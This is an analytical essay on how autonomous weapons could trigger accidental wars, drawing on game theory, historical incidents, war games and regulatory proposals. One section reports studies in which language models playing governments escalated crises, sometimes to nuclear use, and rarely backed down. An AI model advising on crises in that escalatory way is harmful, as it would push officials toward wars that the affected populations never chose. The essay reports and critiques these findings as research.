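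A state could still install a circuit breaker in its own weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes safeguards that automatically restrict what AI systems may do once the intensity of fighting passes a set level. For example, a patrol boat might need human approval for every shot after its second engagement in an hour. An enemy who discovered the limit could trigger it deliberately and then attack, which would be a serious weakness in wartime. On a peacetime patrol, the navy might lose a few uncrewed boats this way, but that would be much less harmful than an unwanted war. A circuit breaker is therefore most practical before a war has started, when it could still prevent one.

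### Malfunction or order?

Even if no machine fires back, the victim's government has to decide what the attack meant. It can seldom tell for certain from the wreckage, so it will rely heavily on what it already believed about its rival.

A victim could reasonably judge a strike to be an accident in a quiet month and deliberate in a crisis, even if the debris were the same. Suppose, as a made-up example, that in a quiet month there is a 1 in 100 chance of an accidental strike across a certain border and a 1 in 2,000 chance of a deliberate one. If a strike occurs, the probability that it was deliberate is about 5 per cent. Now suppose that in a crisis the chance of an accidental strike rises to 1 in 50 and the chance of a deliberate one to 1 in 20. The probability that a strike was deliberate is then about 71 per cent.

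The number of attacks also matters. If twenty came within an hour, the victim would suspect that someone had ordered them. Its government might know that one software flaw could cause them all, but still find that explanation hard to believe while its ships were under attack.

A guilty government would also claim a malfunction, so the victim learns more from actions a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to take, such as warning it while the weapon is still in flight, recalling every other weapon of the same type, or letting foreign inspectors examine the software. These steps have drawbacks for an innocent government too, because recalling its weapons leaves a gap in its defences and opening the software may reveal how to defeat the weapons.

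### Fear of being struck first

A government that is unsure about an attack can wait for better evidence, unless it thinks that waiting is dangerous. The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. Schelling asked whether this fear of the other's fear could multiply a small initial danger, even between two people who reason perfectly.

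His answer was mostly no. In the version in Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book that first appeared in 1960, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering such an attack is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack by both is worth 0. Let *P* be the chance that the other side attacks for some irrational reason, whatever the first side does. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is better as long as

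$$P < 1 - h$$

With *h* at 0.5, a government should wait unless the chance of an irrational attack reaches 50 per cent. If both governments are below their limits and know it, neither has any reason to attack or to fear that the other will attack out of fear, so mutual suspicion doesn't add to the original danger. But if either side is over its limit, both attack.

The value of surprise therefore matters a great deal. If *h* rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 10 per cent. Autonomous weapons could raise *h* if a swarm could destroy most of a rival's aircraft or missiles in the first hour. An accident would then be much more dangerous, even if the weapons rarely failed.

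Schelling found that fear of attack can feed on itself when warning systems make errors. A warning system can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm, and for a given amount of money, fewer misses mean more false alarms. A government that grows more worried will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival notices the higher risk and lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on the numbers, the risk of attack may settle at a new level or keep rising.

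An autonomous weapon's software sets how probable it must be that a target is hostile before the weapon fires. During a crisis, a navy might lower that threshold on its patrol boats from 95 per cent to 80 per cent. If its rival does the same, both sides will have more accidents just when accidents are hardest to explain. Fear can therefore raise *p* as well as *q*.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, distinguished between forces prone to accidents and forces prone to accidental war. Bombers kept constantly in the air may crash more often than bombers on the ground, but an enemy cannot destroy them in a surprise attack. Their government can therefore wait after an ambiguous warning, and the enemy, knowing this, has less reason to panic. The same distinction applies to autonomous weapons. An uncrewed boat that occasionally rams a fishing vessel may be less likely to cause a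 war than a very reliable swarm that threatens the other side's missiles.

### Attacks on nuclear warning systems

The danger is greatest if the mistaken attack hits something connected with nuclear weapons. Klare (2023) explains in *Assessing the Dangers* that the major powers use many of the same early-warning and communications links for their conventional and nuclear forces, mainly to save money. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this "entanglement". If one side disables such a link to win a conventional battle, the other may think a nuclear attack is coming and launch its own weapons before it loses them.

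Klare is writing here mainly about cyberattacks, though he raises a similar worry about very fast missiles. An autonomous weapon could make the same mistake without anyone choosing the target. A drone that attacks any radar matching its target profile cannot distinguish one that also watches for nuclear missiles unless someone has supplied that information.

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones reportedly damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This suggests that such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear escalation. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see the strike as the start of a nuclear attack by Ukraine. The same damage from an American drone would have been much harder to interpret.

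Scharre uses the case of Stanislav Petrov to argue for keeping people in control. In September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a Soviet bunker when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. He thought there was an even chance that the alarm was real. But he distrusted the new system, he could not see why the United States would attack with only five missiles, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He reported a malfunction. An automatic system would have followed its programming, and its programmers might not have anticipated these reasons for doubt.

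People do not always reason as well as Petrov did, and the crew of the USS Vincennes went wrong by ignoring correct data. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that AI systems might not understand the consequences of their actions in a crisis the way people do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, later suggested that current language models might know enough about nuclear strategy to share Petrov's doubts. Time may have helped Petrov as much as judgement did, because his task was to report to his superiors and he could ring the radar stations first.

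### Fewer soldiers at risk

Autonomous weapons may also make governments more willing to enter situations where a mistake could lead to war. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a government can send machines instead of soldiers, fewer of its soldiers die, so it takes less political risk by starting or escalating a conflict. A strong state could invade a weak one with less domestic opposition. The paper also predicts more low-intensity clashes between equally powerful states, any of which might grow into a larger war.

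On this view, better engineering does not help, because more capable weapons can replace more soldiers and are politically easier to use, even if they also kill fewer civilians. Total deaths could also rise. If uncrewed forces halved the deaths in each conflict but governments fought three times as many conflicts, 50% more people would die.

In the earlier formula, this mainly raises *N*, the number of missions near rival forces. It could lead to accidental war if a government sends armed drones into a disputed area where it would never have risked a crew, and then loses control of what happens there. A war that follows directly from the decision to send the drones is not accidental, because that decision is deliberate.

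The argument is plausible, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues mostly reason from general trends and do not measure how much the lower cost changes what governments do. Uncrewed systems can also make retaliation less likely. When Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of a drone. So uncrewed weapons may cause more incidents while making those that destroy only machines easier to forgive. A mistaken attack that kills the other side's sailors would not be easier to forgive.

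### Three mistakes that could have led to war

On the night of 21 October 1904, a Russian fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to fight Japan. Near the Dogger Bank it met some British trawlers, mistook them for Japanese torpedo boats, and opened fire. The Russians sank one trawler, killed two fishermen outright, and hit their own ships. Britain was Japan's ally. The British public was furious, and the Royal Navy prepared for war and shadowed the Russian fleet. But Russia was already fighting Japan, and Britain did not want to join that war. The Russians left several officers in Spain to give evidence, and both governments accepted an international inquiry. The inquiry found that no torpedo boats had been present, and Russia paid compensation.

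In August 1940 a navigational error ended the restraint that Britain and Germany had shown in bombing each other. Although they were already at war, both had at first avoided bombing the other's cities, according to Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. Then some German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler ordered the bombing campaign against London known as the Blitz.

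Lamberth and Scharre present this as simple cause and effect, which probably gives the mistake too much weight. British bombers had been attacking industrial targets in German towns since May, and the German air force hoped that attacking London would draw the remaining British fighters into battle. The error may have brought forward a change that was coming anyway. It also removed a limit within an existing war rather than starting a new one, at a time when neither side had any reason to believe the other's explanations or much wish to hear them.

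The closest modern parallel to a malfunctioning autonomous weapon occurred on 9 March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* reconstructs the flight from official statements. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile for 6 minutes and 46 seconds, including 3 minutes and 46 seconds over Pakistan. It crashed near the town of Mian Channu, damaging some property but hurting nobody. The missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so India could not stop it after launch.

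India handled the aftermath badly. Pakistani officials said India did not use the military hotline, and India made no public statement for two days. Pakistan stopped all flights for nearly six hours and reportedly kept front-line air bases on high alert until 14 March. India then blamed a "technical malfunction", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The inquiry later blamed human error, and the air force dismissed three officers for departing from procedure, according to Janes (2022). The Federation of American Scientists points out that India was trying to export the BrahMos, so it had a financial reason to prefer human error as the explanation.

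Pakistan did not fire back. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) attributes this to several factors. The day after the crash, Pakistan's military said that the missile was "certainly unarmed" and that it would leave India to explain the launch. A ceasefire between the two countries had held for a year, and both were busy with other borders, Pakistan with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. India also expressed regret and opened an inquiry, but only after Pakistan had chosen to wait.

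Good communication therefore explains little of the peaceful outcome. It was a single missile with no warhead, and it came at a quiet time. In May 2025, when the two countries exchanged strikes for four days and India reportedly fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, a stray BrahMos would have looked like another deliberate strike.

Deaths make restraint harder, but Britain accepted an inquiry into the Dogger Bank case even after its citizens had died. This suggests that the Federation of American Scientists goes too far in thinking the 2022 accident would certainly have escalated if the missile had killed or injured anyone. The clearest difference between 1940 and the other two cases is that the countries were already fighting in 1940. In 1904 and 2022, both governments preferred peace, and events moved slowly enough for them to act on that preference. The Russian fleet needed days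 to reach Spain. Pakistan had less than four minutes while the missile was over its territory, but its peacetime rules did not call for immediate action, and it had nothing set to retaliate automatically.

These cases fit the view that the state of relations beforehand matters more than the mistake itself. But three cases cannot prove much, especially since people remember incidents that nearly led to war and forget the rest, and none of the three involved an autonomous weapon.

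### Do wars ever begin by accident?

In *The Causes of War* (1973), a survey of wars since 1700, the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars hardly ever begin by accident. In his account, leaders usually intend to go to war, even when the war turns out in a way they did not intend. Governments fight when both expect to do better by fighting than by negotiating, usually because they disagree about which of them is stronger. A border incident may provide the occasion or the excuse.

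Schelling agreed with part of this. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote in 1960. "Decisions cause war." But he concluded that preventing accidents was therefore only one remedy, and that another was to make sure leaders never felt they had to decide within minutes. He suggested telling the enemy at once that an accident had happened and asking it to take no action until the situation was clear. He also thought that both sides should plan in advance how to stand down from an alert together, since neither would want to relax first.

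The Vincennes incident may be the sceptics' strongest evidence. Iran never accepted that the Americans had shot down its airliner by mistake, but it did not go to war with the United States, and about two weeks later it agreed to a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. A government that doesn't believe the explanation may still decide not to fight because it expects to lose. That reason for restraint is weaker when the two sides are evenly matched, or when each thinks it could win by striking first.

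A historical record with no such wars is also only weak evidence that *q* is low. By the rule used earlier for weapons tests, 300 serious incidents without a war would still be compatible with a *q* of 1 in 100. Supporting the figure of 1 in 1,000 in the first example would take 3,000 comparable incidents without a war. In almost all past incidents, people fired the weapons and governments had hours or days to respond, so the record is a poor guide to automated forces that could fight hundreds of engagements before a government could respond.

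Governments sometimes take the risk more seriously than Blainey did. A lawyer for the Indian government told the Delhi High Court that the BrahMos launch could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He had reason to stress the danger because the case concerned the officers' dismissal. But he was describing his own side's mistake, which governments more often play down.

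Leaders can choose to accept an explanation only if the government responsible has one to give. India's first explanation in 2022 was wrong or at least incomplete, even though the missile was a familiar type and Indian officers had launched it. If a weapon runs an opaque learned model, its owner may need weeks to find out why it fired. In the first hour, the government could truthfully say only that it had given no order. It could also ground its other weapons of that type, which its rival could observe without trusting its word.

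## What war games and experiments show about escalation

Two autonomous forces have never faced each other in a real crisis, so researchers study imaginary ones. In a war game, people play commanders or governments and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. In a survey experiment, each respondent reads one of several versions of a story, and researchers compare the answers across versions. More recently, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play governments. Most of these studies concern *q*, the chance that a mistaken attack leads to war, because they look at what people or models do once a crisis has begun.

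### Autonomous forces on a game board

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published in 2020 by RAND, an American research organisation, included a war game about whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all of them had autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to inadvertent escalation. The lead author, Yuna Wong, said in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the machines escalated in ways the humans did not expect and could not manage. Her team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would much care, but people died in the game, and Wong recalled that this changed it.

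The players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve. This makes some sense as a threat, because a commander who switches a fleet to full autonomy can no longer hold it back, which gives the other side more reason to keep its distance. But the switch also removes the supervisor who might have noticed a misidentified target. If real commanders did the same, *p* would rise during a crisis. The signal might also be missed, because an opponent cannot easily see which setting a drone is on, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

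This was one game, and RAND calls the report exploratory. A tabletop game also contains no real autonomous weapons, so people write rules for what the machines do or decide it during play. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) had to change the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to see how autonomous combat vehicles would perform in small battles. Games like these are good for finding paths to escalation that nobody had thought of. They cannot show how likely any path is, because the designers' assumptions about how fast and how aggressively machines react largely determine the result. No known experiment has put two real, opposing autonomous forces into a crisis.

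A later exercise by the think tank CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested rules for encounters between uncrewed craft in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a scenario set six years in the future, in which the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines. The experts involved concluded that the United States should adopt some rules even if China refused.

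CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the report on that work, presents uncrewed forces as less dangerous in a crisis than RAND does. It warns that either side might drop the rules in a serious confrontation because uncrewed craft put less at stake and so can serve as a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A government could send a drone, or destroy one, to show that it was serious without killing anyone.

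### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether governments react more mildly when no crew is lost. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played American military planners at a regional air headquarters and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same incident. Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and all four people on board had died.

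| Team's response | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a military recovery operation | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that had lost a drone joked about it, with one player asking where to bury the survivors. These teams proposed diplomatic protests, more distant flight paths, a higher state of alert or a show of force. The teams that had lost a crew chose military targets in Katunia, though they tried to limit casualties and avoid a larger war.

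Anger explains only part of the difference. Both groups mostly discussed preventing the next attack and preserving America's reputation. The drone teams worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected, and some of their plans would have made a second incident more dangerous. One team threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again and wanted fighter jets to escort future drones, so a second attack might have killed a pilot.

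The sample was only seven teams. All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended strikes, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three crewed ones. The difference is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is much less certain. Even if each drone team had a 50 per cent chance of recommending strikes, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the four did.

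To compensate for the small sample, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar story to 158 American officers in a survey experiment. They chose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot in the story had been rescued or captured, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

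Real governments have sometimes behaved the same way. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the games with crewed aircraft probably overstate how often a government would strike, because Lin-Greenberg's players were advising a commander, and presidents can reject military advice. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force but did not attack.

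### Do machines raise or lower the danger?

RAND's players lost control of a conflict between machines, while Lin-Greenberg's players treated the loss of a machine as hardly worth a fight. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the games tested different parts of a crisis. Lin-Greenberg's aircraft was remotely piloted rather than autonomous, carried no weapons, and did not react to the attack. Katunia could not react either, because it existed only in a written scenario, and the players had half an hour to calm each other down. A flash war would remove that half hour, and a government can disregard the loss of a drone only if it can decide to do so before its other drones fire back.

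Deaths mattered in both games. Killing people changed the mood in RAND's game, and it separated Lin-Greenberg's two groups. The important question about an unintended engagement is therefore what the autonomous weapon hit. If it destroyed an uncrewed boat, the drone teams are the better guide to how the victim would respond, and *q* is probably low. If it killed the crew of a patrol vessel, the crewed teams are the better guide, however few people were aboard the weapon that fired.

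Confrontations may also become more frequent, so a milder response to each incident does not necessarily mean fewer wars. Lin-Greenberg found in a separate war game that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone when they expected little retaliation. In a later talk, summarised in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, he said that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so conflicts become more frequent but generally less intense. *q* may therefore fall while *N*, the number of missions, rises. None of these games measured either change well enough to show which is larger.

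### After a misfire

In Lin-Greenberg's scenario, Katunia meant to shoot down the aircraft. A victim might be more forgiving if the attacker blamed a machine, but little direct evidence exists. The best available experiment is about the government whose weapon misfired rather than the victim.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a war game with 214 people from universities, the military, intelligence and government. The players formed 48 teams, each advising the American president in a crisis near Taiwan, where a US carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. In the first move, the teams recommended rules for when to fire and how to use a new AI weapon. In the second move, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. They then planned what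 the United States should do next.

The scenario varied in whether the weapon was accurate, whether its crew was well trained, and whether China tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo after the misfire. Only China's behaviour had a statistically significant effect on what the teams recommended.

The experiment is too small to show that experts ignore a weapon's error rate when deciding how freely to use it, which would be worrying if true. If the 48 teams were split evenly, each comparison was between two groups of 24. With groups that small, only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in how often teams choose an action can be detected reliably, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

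The teams were not very conciliatory after the misfire. Of those that had acted aggressively in the first move, 94 per cent did so again in the second. Even among teams that had begun with de-escalatory actions, 65 per cent took aggressive ones after their own weapon had hurt people by mistake. These figures combine the games in which China escalated with those in which it did not, and they depend on how the researchers classified each action. Still, they suggest that many teams' actions would have made a claim of malfunction harder to believe.

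*Out of the Loop* (2025), a survey experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, suggests another way automation could raise the danger. British members of parliament and two samples of the British public read a story about a Russian invasion of Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz found that a nuclear threat could be more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because a leader who has handed over the decision cannot lose his nerve. RAND's players seem to have had a similar idea when they used autonomy settings to show resolve. But automating the decision also removes the person who might recognise a false alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did. An automated threat could therefore make deliberate war less likely and accidental war more likely. The study was about nuclear weapons, and people may react differently to a threat from an autonomous patrol boat.

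### Language models as governments

Experiments in which a language model plays a government test the model as an adviser or decision-maker, not as a weapon. The software that guides a loitering munition does not process diplomatic messages or evaluate sanctions. These simulations therefore provide almost no evidence about *p*. They are relevant to *q*, because a government trying to interpret a mistaken attack might ask a language model what to do, or might one day let it decide.

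In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional countries that could trade, negotiate, arm or attack. All five models escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful.

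Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison by giving their Taiwan game to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Each model had to simulate a team of human experts, including their discussion. In every set-up the researchers ran 80 simulated games, with ten teams for each of the eight versions of the scenario.

Overall, the models' choices looked fairly similar to those of the human experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so by this count the more capable models were further from the experts. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

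The models were somewhat less likely than people to stay restrained after a restrained start:

| Players | Aggressive in move two after an aggressive first move | Aggressive in move two after a de-escalatory first move |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The second column has wide margins of error. The human figure could be from about 50 to 78 per cent, so GPT-4 may not differ from people.

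The models' sensitivity to the set-up is more troubling than their average aggressiveness. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to hold fire. The priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalation. The models may have been following these instructions, since avoiding escalation came last. But a president who gave these instructions would probably not have expected them to make war more likely.

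Longer simulated discussions also led to more aggressive choices, but the discussions were poor imitations of real ones. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. A human team of either kind would surely have behaved differently. The models were therefore poor stand-ins for particular people, even where their average choices matched those of the experts.

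### Newer models and nuclear crises

Later studies have tested newer models, though AI companies replace models faster than researchers can publish about them. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark (2025) gave 400 expert-written scenarios to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2 72B. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model favoured intervention significantly more than Claude and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If these differences persisted in models that governments used, advice on the same incident could depend on which country asked and which company's model it had bought. The benchmark cannot show how a crisis develops, because its questions are separate and no opponent responds to the model's choices.

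In a preprint from early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw.

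These results are alarming if they carry over to real advice, but there are good reasons to doubt that they do so directly. The models were playing a game about nuclear crises, and much of their training text about such games is strategic theory and fiction in which somebody escalates. People also take more risks in games than in life, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges about his own players. A fair test would give human experts the same rules and opponents. The pattern is also not entirely new. According to Lamparth and colleagues, early American attempts to replace human players with computer models also led to play that was more "rational" and used nuclear weapons more often.

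Researchers do not agree on what makes language models escalate. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes as reasonable one of Payne's hypotheses, that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method is meant to make models more helpful and less harmful, so aggression would be a surprising result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) have AI players act as two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. They argue that the source of the escalation is still unknown and should be investigated.

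If training creates a model's tendency to escalate, a developer may be able to reduce it with different training. If the tendency comes from the wording of the scenario, better training might do little, and officials would have to word their questions carefully. In either case, testing one model would not establish how its successor behaves.

The experiments also largely leave out the most likely use of these models in a real crisis, which is to advise an official who then decides. Lamparth's experts and models played separately, and Payne's models played only each other. An official might reject aggressive advice that the model would have acted on alone, or might trust the model too much, as the Patriot crews did with their computer.

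## A general ban or rules graded by risk

Most proposed rules for autonomous weapons aim to protect civilians rather than to prevent accidental wars, but they could affect every factor in the risk of one. A ban on some weapons would reduce *N*, the number of missions near rival forces. A rule that weapons must behave predictably would reduce *p*, the chance that a mission goes wrong. A limit on what an error can destroy would reduce *q*, the chance that the error leads to war.

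### Three positions

Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that leads the main campaign, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others rather than ban them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would let the others attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and enemy radars. Most states in the CCW talks support a binding treaty, and many of them want it to combine prohibitions and restrictions in this way.

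They mainly argue that everyone needs the same rules. Austria warned in September 2026 that a patchwork of national approaches could undermine international law, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. New Zealand argued that a binding treaty would set common standards and make states more likely to obey the laws of war.

Russia replied at the same meeting that existing law is enough. It saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions, thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States wants states to work out in more detail how existing law applies. In November it proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

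Existing law does little to prevent accidental war. International humanitarian law governs how states fight once an armed conflict exists, and it mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. A patrol boat that misidentifies a rival's warship as an attacker in peacetime may harm none of these people. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but it doesn't cover how to test or supervise a weapon on patrol. The ICRC's proposed treaty would partly share this weakness. If autonomous weapons could attack only warships, tanks and radars, fewer civilians would die, but a mistake would be more likely to hit the kind of target that could start a war.

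The third position is to grade weapons by risk and regulate each grade differently. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a ban on "unpredictable" weapons needs a threshold, because predictability is a matter of degree. They also think predictability should not be the only criterion, since a very unpredictable weapon that can do almost no damage might be acceptable under some conditions. Grading is compatible with a two-tier treaty, since the grades could determine which weapons it bans and which it restricts.

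### How a weapon gets its grade

Blanchard and colleagues adapt their method from the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to assess the risks of global warming. An assessor examines four factors for a particular weapon in a particular setting.

Hazard is any feature of the weapon that could cause harm. It includes how much the weapon does without supervision, whether it learns, how far and how long it can operate, and what payload it carries. Exposure is everything within the weapon's reach, such as civilians, soldiers and power plants, as well as legal principles that its use might violate. Vulnerability is how easily those people and things could be harmed. Villagers who have no warning of an attack, or cannot afford to leave, are more vulnerable than others at the same distance. Response is whatever reduces the risk, including remote shutdown, software that confines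 the weapon to an area, independent audits, and mandatory reporting.

No formula combines the four. The assessor has to consider how the details affect one another, because some add up, some make each other worse, and some set off a chain of further effects. For example, a long range is more dangerous if the radio link often fails, since the weapon can then travel further without anyone able to stop it. The assessor also considers outside pressures, such as a political crisis that rushes a weapon into service without full testing, and the risks of regulation itself, such as losing a weapon that would have spared civilians.

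From all this the assessor judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. All four factors affect severity, while likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. Blanchard and colleagues then read the grade from a matrix, which they offer as a starting point:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
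| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The last step accounts for the strength of the evidence. An estimate based on years of field data deserves more confidence than a guess about a new weapon. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a likelihood below 20 per cent based on weak evidence could count the same as one between 20 and 40 per cent based on strong evidence. A government that has hardly tested a weapon would then get a worse grade than if it had strong evidence for the same estimate.

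### A ship's gun and a group of drones

Blanchard and colleagues do not grade any actual weapon, so the following scores are only an illustration. The two examples are a gun that defends a warship against missiles and a group of six loitering munitions that search a disputed border for armoured vehicles.

| | Ship's gun | Six loitering munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Short range, fixed rule, fires only at fast incoming objects | Wide search area, same learned model in all six |
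| Exposure | Aircraft near the ship | Border troops, villagers and their vehicles |
| Vulnerability | Friendly pilots know to keep away | Nobody on the ground has any warning |
| Response | A supervisor can switch it off | No radio link, but flights end after an hour |
| Severity of a wrong attack | Serious | Major |
| Likelihood in a year | 2%, strong evidence | 15%, weak evidence |
| Grade | Negligible | Low, or High after allowing for weak evidence |

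A government could improve the drones' grade from High to Low in two ways. It could use a smaller warhead, which might reduce the severity from major to moderate. Or it could do enough realistic testing to turn weak evidence into strong, provided that the tests confirmed the 15 per cent figure. Under this method, then, a payload cap and some of the information that development transparency would provide can both improve a weapon's grade.

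The matrix is too coarse for rare disasters, though. Its first column covers both a 1 in 10,000 chance and a 19 per cent chance. The grade also depends on whether the likelihood is measured per mission or per year. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong attack on each mission and flies 10,000 missions a year, the chance of at least one wrong attack in the year is about 63 per cent. For major harm, the risk would be graded Low per mission but Extreme per year. Blanchard and colleagues suggest replacing the columns with a continuous scale, which would distinguish between chances that now share a column, but regulators would still have to specify the period that the likelihood covers.

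The grade for the ship's gun also reflects little of the risk of accidental war. The gun might shoot down a rival's reconnaissance aircraft during a crisis, and the retaliation could do far more harm than the shot. Assessors could allow for this by listing the rival's crewed ships, aircraft and warning radars under exposure and counting likely retaliation towards severity. The same gun might then be graded a negligible risk in mid-ocean and a high risk ten kilometres from a hostile fleet. The method permits this because it grades a weapon in its setting, but a treaty would need a way to change the grade when a crisis began.

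### Who decides what is tolerable

A grade shows how dangerous a weapon is but not whether anyone should accept the danger. Blanchard and colleagues call the amount of risk a community is willing to take its risk appetite. They suggest estimating it with a formula that the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy devised for weighing principles against each other. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is

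$$R = \frac{I \times a}{C \times b}$$

*I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, and *a* is that principle's general importance. *C* is how much the weapon matters for a competing interest, such as national security, and *b* is that interest's general importance. A high *R* favours protecting the principle with stricter rules for the weapon.

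Blanchard and colleagues decline to put numbers in the formula because people would see them as arbitrary. But invented numbers show a difficulty, which is that the result for the same weapon can depend on a country's situation. Suppose that *a* and *b* are equal, and that a loitering munition interferes seriously with the principle, so *I* is 4. A country at peace might think the weapon only moderately useful and put *C* at 2, so *R* is 2, which favours restriction. A country fighting off an invasion might put *C* at 4, so *R* is 1 and neither consideration outweighs the other.

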